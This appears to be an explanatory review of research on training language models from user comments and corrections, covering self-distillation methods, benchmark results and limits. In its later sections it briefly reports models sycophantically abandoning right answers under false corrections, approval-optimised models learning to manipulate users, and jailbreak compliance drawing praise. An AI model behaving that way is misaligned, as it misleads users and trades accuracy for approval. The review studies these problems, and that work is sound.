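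The log ratio also differs from a true advantage in two ways. True advantages average zero over the policy's own choices, but after "Dear Priya,", the log ratios average 0.60 × (−1.39) + 0.20 × 1.25 + 0.20 × (−0.29) = −0.64. This constant offset is harmless, as it is in COACH. More importantly, the log ratio measures agreement with the teacher, not reward. If starting with "I" is worse than starting with "The", true advantages would keep lowering the probability of "I" towards zero. SDPO stops lowering it at 15%, because that is the probability the teacher gave it. COACH's convergence proof therefore doesn't show that SDPO finds the best policy for Sam.

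SDPO resembles DAgger in that the learner trains on situations it got into itself, and a teacher indicates what to do in each one. Hübotter and colleagues note this connection. But DAgger's expert knows how to do the task, so its answers remain valid, whereas SDPO's teacher is the learner itself, given the comment as a hint. This teacher changes during training, and its probabilities apply only to one comment on one answer.

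The teacher can also have information that the student never will. If Sam comments "you forgot to say it's in room 4", the student may learn to make up room numbers, as it could from Sam's edit. DAgger's guarantee requires a learner that can match its expert, which is impossible when the right answer depends on information that only the expert has. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li, 2026) reviews dozens of variants of self-distillation and mentions a related side effect. When the teacher has very detailed information, the student may learn to express less uncertainty, which improves its results on familiar problems but worsens them on unfamiliar ones.

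### Words against a right/wrong reward

The usual baseline in these studies is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which trains the model only on whether each answer was right. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, every token in those two gets an advantage of +0.75 and every token in the other six gets −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

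Hübotter and colleagues compared the methods on 131 programming problems from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| None | 27.9% |
| GRPO | 41.2% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers written with the feedback | 42.7% |
| SDPO | 48.8% |

SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. The fine-tuning method, which is close to the older approach of training on revisions, needed twice as many as SDPO for the same number of training steps.

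The feedback in this experiment consisted of error messages, failed tests and, where available, a correct answer that the model had written in another attempt, rather than comments from people. After 60 training steps, the model solved 39.9% of problems when the feedback contained only the program's output, 42.6% when it contained only a correct answer and 48.3% when it contained both. A remark like "shorter, please" comes with no correct answer. The method also depends on how well the model can use the feedback. With the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO.

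The teacher doesn't have to be able to solve the problem, however. In another test, the researchers trained the model on one very hard problem at a time, using feedback from its failed attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for sampling repeatedly from the untrained model and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in the prompt. Yet on most of the hard problems tested, the model had never succeeded when it first retried with the feedback. A comment can apparently help a model recognise a bad step before the model can write a good answer. The results cover only nine very hard problems, and the researchers had left out any that none of the three methods solved.

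### Learning from the revision, or from the critique itself

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests two other ways of using comments. One is a version of self-distillation in which the model writes a second answer after reading a critique, and training then changes how likely it is to write that answer without the critique. This is like the older approach, except that a reward determines whether the model learns to imitate or avoid each revision, and how strongly.

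The reward for a revision has to be compared with the right average. Suppose a quarter of the first answers are right, and all of the revisions are. If we subtract the average reward of the revisions, as is usual, every revision has an advantage of 0, and the model learns nothing from a critique that worked perfectly. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first answers, which gives each revision an advantage of +0.75. In their tests, this worked better than subtracting the usual average, and both methods worked better than fine-tuning on correct revisions.

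Their other method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the critique of its own answer, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The model can therefore learn from every critique, even when all its answers are wrong. It can also later critique its own answers and use the critiques to revise them, though the gains level off after a few rounds.

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. The table shows how well the learner did on its first answer, with no critique available:

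| Task | No training | GRPO | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic puzzles | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| Stories, scored from 1 to 10 by a model | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains were large on logic puzzles and stories but small in mathematics. Song and colleagues also tried adding the critiques to GRPO and rewarding both answers. On the logic puzzles, this improved the first answer no more than ordinary GRPO did, since the model can earn reward by using the critique when it has one. On one puzzle about matrices, however, accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 12.5% for ordinary GRPO.

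The researchers tested whether the words mattered by replacing each critique with a bare statement that the answer was correct or incorrect. Learning from revisions was then much less effective, so the benefit came partly from the content of the critiques, not just from having a second try.

### Why a perfect solution can be poor feedback

A complete, correct solution contains more information than a comment on one mistake, so it might seem to be the best thing to show the teacher. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found otherwise. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 282 mathematics problems and tested it on 30 others, with 12 attempts at each:

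| What the model learned from | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the most common answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right/wrong reward (GRPO) | 19.72% | 26.67% |
| A reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% |
| A critique that followed the model's own steps | 35.83% | 56.67% |

On average accuracy, the critiques beat the right/wrong reward by 16.11 percentage points and the reference solutions by 5.27.

Kara and Ersoy explain the difference by looking at the advantages of individual tokens. When a reference solution uses different notation, wording or methods from the model's answer, the teacher gives a lower probability to nearly everything the model wrote, including correct steps. In one example, nearly all the tokens in an entirely correct answer received negative advantages. The same could happen if Sam responded to a good email by writing another that began "Hi Priya, quick update".

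The critiques avoided this by copying the model's correct steps word for word, replacing the first mistake and continuing in the same style. When a critique called a step correct without repeating it, the correct tokens still received negative advantages. When it quoted a mistake before correcting it, the mistaken tokens received positive advantages. Kara and Ersoy suspect that the teacher tends to repeat whatever text is in its prompt, right or wrong.

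QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, wrote the critiques after seeing the reference solutions, and when an answer was wrong, its critique included a full corrected solution. The study therefore mainly compares two ways of presenting a solution, which makes its result less relevant to ordinary human comments than it first appears. A person who writes "step 3 is wrong" doesn't copy out the steps or provide a correction, although another model could add both.

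The test also had only 30 problems, so the 13-point lead over reference solutions when scored on the most common answer amounts to four problems. The researchers chose each method's best result from several points in training.

### When the model misreads the comment

SDPO assumes the model can already use a comment, and never trains it to do so. In *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) train the teacher as well. An answer's score is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, which measures how strongly the teacher favours that answer. The researchers train the teacher to give correct answers a high score and incorrect ones a low score, then train the student to match the teacher as before. They update the teacher once for every five student updates.

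On LiveCodeBench, again with Qwen3-8B, this method solved 49.62% of problems, compared with 47.33% for SDPO and 45.61% for GRPO. The gap was larger on science questions when the model criticised its own wrong answers, where the trained teacher led to an average accuracy of 78.14%, against 74.87% for SDPO. Training took 30% to 55% longer.

When the researchers trained models on difficult mathematics problems, however, SDPO's performance collapsed. Training the teacher only delayed the collapse, and GRPO did best. The same thing happened with a model that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. Li and colleagues suggest that matching an imprecise teacher word by word can reinforce faulty reasoning. Song and colleagues' methods improved on GRPO in mathematics, but they kept the reward and used critiques from a much stronger model.

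The repair also requires knowing which answers are correct. Tests can show whether a computer program is correct, but not whether an email is short enough for Sam.

*Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces FIRE, a method meant to prevent such collapses by limiting how far each token's probabilities can move in one update. FIRE uses feedback only on wrong answers, and trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. If the feedback on a wrong answer would cause too large a change, FIRE removes one part of the feedback at a time to find which part is responsible, then reduces that part's influence. Like the trained teacher, FIRE needs a way to check answers.

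### Habits that the comment didn't ask for

If the teacher isn't an exact copy of the student, their probabilities may differ for reasons unrelated to the comment. Suppose the teacher is a larger model that starts emails with "Greetings". A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities will learn to write "Greetings" too, although Sam asked only for a shorter email. Self-distillation can have a milder form of this problem, because its teacher is often an average of earlier versions of the student.

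In *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation*, Moeini, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate the teacher's probabilities with and without the comment, and change the student only where the two differ. If the teacher gives "Greetings" a probability of 40% either way, the student's probability of writing it stays the same, apart from the rescaling that makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

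They argue that the log ratio is a poor measure of that difference, because it exaggerates small changes to unlikely tokens. Their own score divides an increase by the most the probability could have risen, and a decrease by the most it could have fallen:

| Token | Without the comment | With the comment | Log ratio | Their score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 95% | 98% | 0.03 | 0.60 |
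| Wrong | 1% | 1.2% | 0.18 | 0.002 |

The comment supports the wrong token more strongly than the right one, as measured by the log ratio. In a small artificial task, this was enough to make a student prefer the wrong token.

Moeini and colleagues combined their score with training the student partly on answers that the teacher wrote after seeing the comment. A language model supplied the comments. The student recalled 98.3% of 20 made-up facts that appeared only in the comments, compared with 61.0% for SDPO. In a test of planning for robots, it met the requirements 82.1% of the time, compared with 73.7% for SDPO. The differences in biology, materials science and tool use were too small to be clear.

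A model trained with a rival method recalled only 41.7% of the facts. That method also compared the teacher with and without the comment, but it used log ratios and trained only on the student's answers. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the new score or from the teacher's answers, so these results don't show that unwanted habits were the main problem.

### A comment applied too widely

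Sam asked for one shorter email. Training on that comment changes weights that the model also uses for other requests, so the model may also write shorter letters of condolence and leave steps out of instructions. SDPO scores the words of the email that Sam commented on, but it has no rule for which other requests the comment should affect.

Training a model on one kind of task can make it worse at others. Training Qwen3-8B on programming problems with SDPO lowered its score on a creative-writing test from 13.7 to 11.1. GRPO lowered it to 10.8, and fine-tuning on answers written with the feedback lowered it to 8.9. In one set of experiments by Moeini and colleagues, a model trained on tool use scored lower on science questions than the untrained model. But these tests measure a general loss of ability, not whether a model applies a particular comment in the wrong place.

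*RLVF* (2024), by Stephan and colleagues, deals with comments that a model applies too widely. Hübotter and colleagues describe this kind of method as pairing answers from before and after the feedback, then training on the pairs with DPO. The developer can use the pairs to limit where a comment applies. If a user asks for shorter emails about meetings, for example, the developer can mark the shorter version as better for those emails and train the model to keep its original answer for letters of condolence.

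Someone still has to decide how widely the comment applies. "Shorter, please" could apply to this email, to every email Sam sends to colleagues or to everything the model writes for Sam. If the developer uses another model to choose the examples, that model's prediction of what Sam meant becomes part of the training data.

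## Do corrections from real users make language models better?

People often send chatbots messages like Sam's "shorter, please" without meaning to train anything. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort the messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of users' messages opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, and 27% asked for another try and gave feedback. Another 5% repeated a request without feedback, and 1% expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages asked for another try and gave feedback. A company with millions of users therefore gets a huge number of corrections without paying for them, but nobody has checked whether they are right or whether they apply to anyone else.

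### Training on the user's next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used these follow-ups to train models with SDPO, the self-distillation method that scores each token of an answer. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Training then discourages the extra words rather than the whole answer. If the user changes the subject instead, for example by asking for 27 × 4 after getting an email draft, the scores stay close to zero and the model learns almost nothing.

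The training data came from WildFeedback, a selection of about 3% of WildChat in which users had reacted to the answers. The researchers used 14,000 conversations containing about 50,000 interactions, each consisting of the conversation so far, an answer and the user's next message. The table shows scores before and after training. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers an answer to a reference answer, adjusted for length. IFEval tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check. The hard prompts are about mathematics and coding.

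| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B after supervised fine-tuning | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Only one model made a large gain, and it got worse on hard prompts. The other changes are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on random WildChat conversations instead, it reached 50.7 on AlpacaEval but fell to 13.4 on hard prompts.

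GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers in these logs, so the data was off-policy. The models were learning how to change text they might never have written themselves, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the updates. But the improvement didn't come from copying the logged answers. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate them cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, partly because older chatbots such as GPT-3.5 Turbo do worse on many of these tests.

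### Does this maximise what the user wants?

The researchers also argue that, in an idealised case, the method maximises a reward that only the user knows. Let r(x, y, o) be the value to the user of an exchange in which the model gives answer y to request x and the user replies o. The argument needs two assumptions. The first is that users choose replies in proportion to e to the power r(x, y, o), multiplied by how common each reply is for that request. The second is that a model that has seen the reply changes its probabilities for different answers exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Then, averaged over the user's possible replies,

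average of log [ π(y | x, o) / π(y | x) ] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

Here r(x, y) is the average value of the answer, and Z(x, y) is the average of e to the power r(x, y, o) over the replies that are common for that request.

Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are unrealistic. But even if both hold, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because Z also depends on the answer. Suppose one answer is worth 10 to Sam and another is worth 0, whatever Sam replies. Then r and log Z are both 10 for the first answer and both 0 for the second. Since r minus log Z is 0 for both answers, the method doesn't favor the better one. Under these assumptions, the average measures how much the user's reply depends on the answer, and a terrible answer can provoke a distinctive reply as easily as an excellent one. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments.

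### Where complaints helped and where they hurt

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) reported less encouraging results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They studied WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from a site where people compare chatbots. In 109 hand-labelled conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. We can learn a lot about what users want from their complaints, which were usually about poor answers rather than refusals, since the chatbots refused fewer than 3% of requests.

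Praise was a worse guide for training. Some LMSYS users praised a model for complying with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety rules. Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise would teach it to comply with such prompts.

To test complaints as training data, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints. They gave it either the request alone or the request with the old answer and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two small models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations with each kind of new answer. The tests were MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users.

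| Source of complaints | Model | MT-Bench: request only | MT-Bench: with complaint | WildBench: request only | WildBench: with complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMSYS | Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint improved results in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench but worsened them in all four on WildBench. Both Vicuna models trained with complaints did worse on WildBench than the untrained Vicuna, which scored 26.0. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already give clear instructions, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely.

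The data also included many messages wrongly flagged as feedback. GPT-4o-mini had picked out the complaints, and in the hand-labelled conversations only 61% of the messages it flagged were actually feedback.

### Turning follow-ups into rewrites

Jin and colleagues also trained on improved answers, but their model wrote the improvements itself. They replaced ChatGPT's answers in the WildChat logs with answers from Llama-3.1-8B, then had Llama revise each unsatisfactory answer using the user's follow-up. They discarded revisions that a reward model scored lower than the original and used DPO to train Llama to prefer the remaining revisions. To isolate the effect of the feedback, they also trained a version on new answers that Llama wrote without seeing its first attempt or the follow-up.

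| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's original answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites without the feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites with the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |

OpenAI's o3 model made the comparisons with ChatGPT, taking into account each user's earlier conversations. In a smaller study, ten people preferred the model trained with feedback to the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

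About 70% of the improvement over ChatGPT's answers, and nearly all of the improvement on AlpacaEval, came without the feedback. Training on the feedback without filtering raised the score in the comparison with ChatGPT by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 with filtering in the same experiment. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using the reward model to select good answers. The users' complaints were about ChatGPT's answers, so some may not have applied to the Llama answers that replaced them.

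### Not every follow-up is a correction

Suppose the model drafts Sam's email with the wrong day, and Sam replies, "It's Thursday, not Tuesday. Can you make it friendlier? And what's the weather tomorrow?" Sam had asked for Thursday, so the first point corrects a real mistake. The second is a matter of taste, and the third is a new task. The model shouldn't be trained to write a friendly email with a weather forecast whenever someone reports a change of date.

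Liu and colleagues' results show how often a follow-up changes the task. They used a reward model to compare answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with and without the user's follow-up complaint. For the WildChat requests, the answer written with the complaint won 44% of the time when the reward model was given both of the user's messages, but 9% of the time when it was given only the original request. The new answers contained things that the user hadn't asked for in the original request.

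Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, introduced a method in August 2026 that sorts feedback before learning from it. The method, SLIFT, has the model split each message into separate points and give each point one of three labels:

- **Fix:** every fully correct answer to the original request would have to satisfy this point ("Thursday, not Tuesday").
- **Spec:** the point is compatible with the request, but a correct answer could leave it out ("friendlier").
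- **Null:** the point is unclear, conflicts with the request or asks for something else (the weather).

In one set of real conversations, Qwen3-8B labelled 19% of the points Fix, 43% Spec and 38% Null. SLIFT ignores the Null points and uses self-distillation to build the Fix points into the model's normal behaviour. It trains a second small set of weights on the Spec points. When the model drafts an answer to a new request, this second set checks the draft and either keeps it or suggests a change, which the model then makes. With Ministral3-14B, this check changed about 12% of the answers on AlpacaEval.

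Li and colleagues trained two models on 15,000 examples of real feedback and compared SLIFT with SDPO, which learns from the whole message:

| Model | Test | Untrained | SDPO | SLIFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 44.5 | 41.8 | 47.7 |
| | IFEval | 82.6 | 79.8 | 86.4 |
| Ministral3-14B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 63.8 | 60.8 | 66.4 |
| | IFEval | 65.9 | 63.5 | 69.7 |

In Li and colleagues' experiments, SDPO made both models worse on both tests, although one of them, Qwen3-8B, had improved in Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiments. The two teams used different selections from WildChat, and Li and colleagues trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole model. They don't establish which difference matters. Poor data may not fully explain the decline, because Kleine Buening and colleagues saw a small gain on AlpacaEval even with random conversations.

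It is also unclear how much of SLIFT's advantage comes from treating Fix and Spec points differently. When the researchers trained the main part of Ministral3-14B on both kinds and still ignored the Null points, the model scored 64.6 on AlpacaEval, 1.7 points below the full method but 3.9 above SDPO. The sorting may not account for all of that 3.9-point gap, because SLIFT also used a higher learning rate than SDPO and an extra penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour.

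### When the user is wrong

A false correction can meet both requirements for useful feedback listed in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), which are an informative message and a model that can interpret it. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, gets the answer "Canberra" and replies, "No, it's Sydney." If the reply lowers the model's probability for "Canberra" from 95% to 20%, self-distillation gives "Canberra" an advantage of log(0.20 / 0.95) = −1.56. Training then makes the model less likely to give the right answer, including to other users.

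Small models often defer to a user who suggests a wrong answer. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After a model had answered a multiple-choice question correctly, the user replied, "I think the answer is X", where X was a wrong option. Models trained as assistants switched to the user's answer on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right. When the same claim appeared in the original question, they followed it only 12% to 52% of the time.

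Most of these models gave in almost as often when they had been confident in their answers. All the assistant versions of OLMo-2 changed their answers on every question where they had favored the right answer by the largest margins. Qwen2.5 was an exception and changed its answer on only about a quarter of such questions. The models had to reply with a single letter, without any reasoning, and they are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

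A model that never accepted corrections would also be a poor learner, because users are often right. In Lee (2026), *Room to Reconsider*, the user expressed doubt ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?") without suggesting another answer. When Qwen3-4B could write up to 1,024 tokens before giving its final answer, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy from 66.0% to 71.7%. With a limit of 96 tokens, accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

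Lee gives a simple rule for when doubt helps. If the model corrects a share c of its wrong answers and abandons a share k of its right ones, doubt raises accuracy only if the model starts below

c / (c + k)

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this is 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136), or 76%. A model that is usually right has more right answers that it could abandon. In a test where Qwen3-4B answered without reasoning, Lee also tried to suppress deference by adjusting the model's internal activity. This stopped it from abandoning right answers but also prevented nearly all of its corrections of wrong answers.

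This may be a problem for self-distillation, because the teacher in SDPO also has no chance to reason about the user's message. But neither Lee nor Yao and colleagues trained models on the users' objections, so their results show that false corrections can mislead a teacher but don't show how much training on them would harm a model.

SLIFT offers some protection against users' false claims. Its instructions tell the model not to treat a user's statement as evidence that the original request required what the user said. A false claim shouldn't count as a Fix, but the model has to recognise that it is false. *Pigeonholing* (2026) proposes a training method intended to improve both self-correction and robustness to users' errors.

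### Learning to please

A model that learns from its users may also learn to manipulate them for approval. Williams and colleagues reported evidence of this in 2024 in models optimised for users' approval. Those models learned from ratings, though, and corrections might have a different effect. Training on ratings makes a model repeat whatever earned a high score, including flattery. Self-distillation reinforces a phrase only if the user's next message makes the model more likely to write it.

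A delighted reply to flattery might do that, however. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could deliberately steer a model toward unsafe behaviour over many conversations, and that their method can't by itself distinguish harmless messages from hostile ones.

### One model for everyone, or one each?

A sincere and accurate correction may still apply only to the person who made it. Jin and colleagues examined the conversations of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 36% preferred concise answers, 50% preferred fuller ones and 14% had no clear preference. If a shared model learns from one user's request for shorter answers, it will suit users who prefer concise answers better but suit those who prefer fuller ones worse.

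One alternative is to adapt a separate copy of the model to each user. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries written for beginners. The judge preferred the adapted Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. The adapted model matched or beat a model that had a full description of the user's tastes in its prompt. When the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the adapted model's summaries soon changed to match. In another test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, such as avoiding emojis and leaving out empty praise, without losing the earlier ones.

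Real people would be harder to learn from than the simulated user, which commented on every answer and talked only about its own preferences. When Li and colleagues had a language model assess feedback from simulated and real users, it rated 97% of the simulated feedback as fully usable but only 50% of the real feedback. The judge in the summary experiment was also instructed to consider only style and ignore whether the answers were true, so a model that became briefer or more casual would still have won if its answers left out important facts or got them wrong.

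Another option is to keep one set of weights and give the model a written description of each user. Jin and colleagues tried this with their feedback-trained model. Its answers suited the user's known preferences better than ChatGPT's answers did in 62.5% of comparisons with a description and 54.6% without one. With the description, it followed instructions slightly less well, winning 44.5% of comparisons on that measure instead of 45.5%.

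A shared model can also learn from a wider range of people. With the same amount of data, Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from ten. Giving each user a separate copy would lose this benefit, but a false correction would then affect only the person who made it. That person could still do a lot of damage to their own copy, since 50 messages were enough to change how Qwen3-4B wrote.
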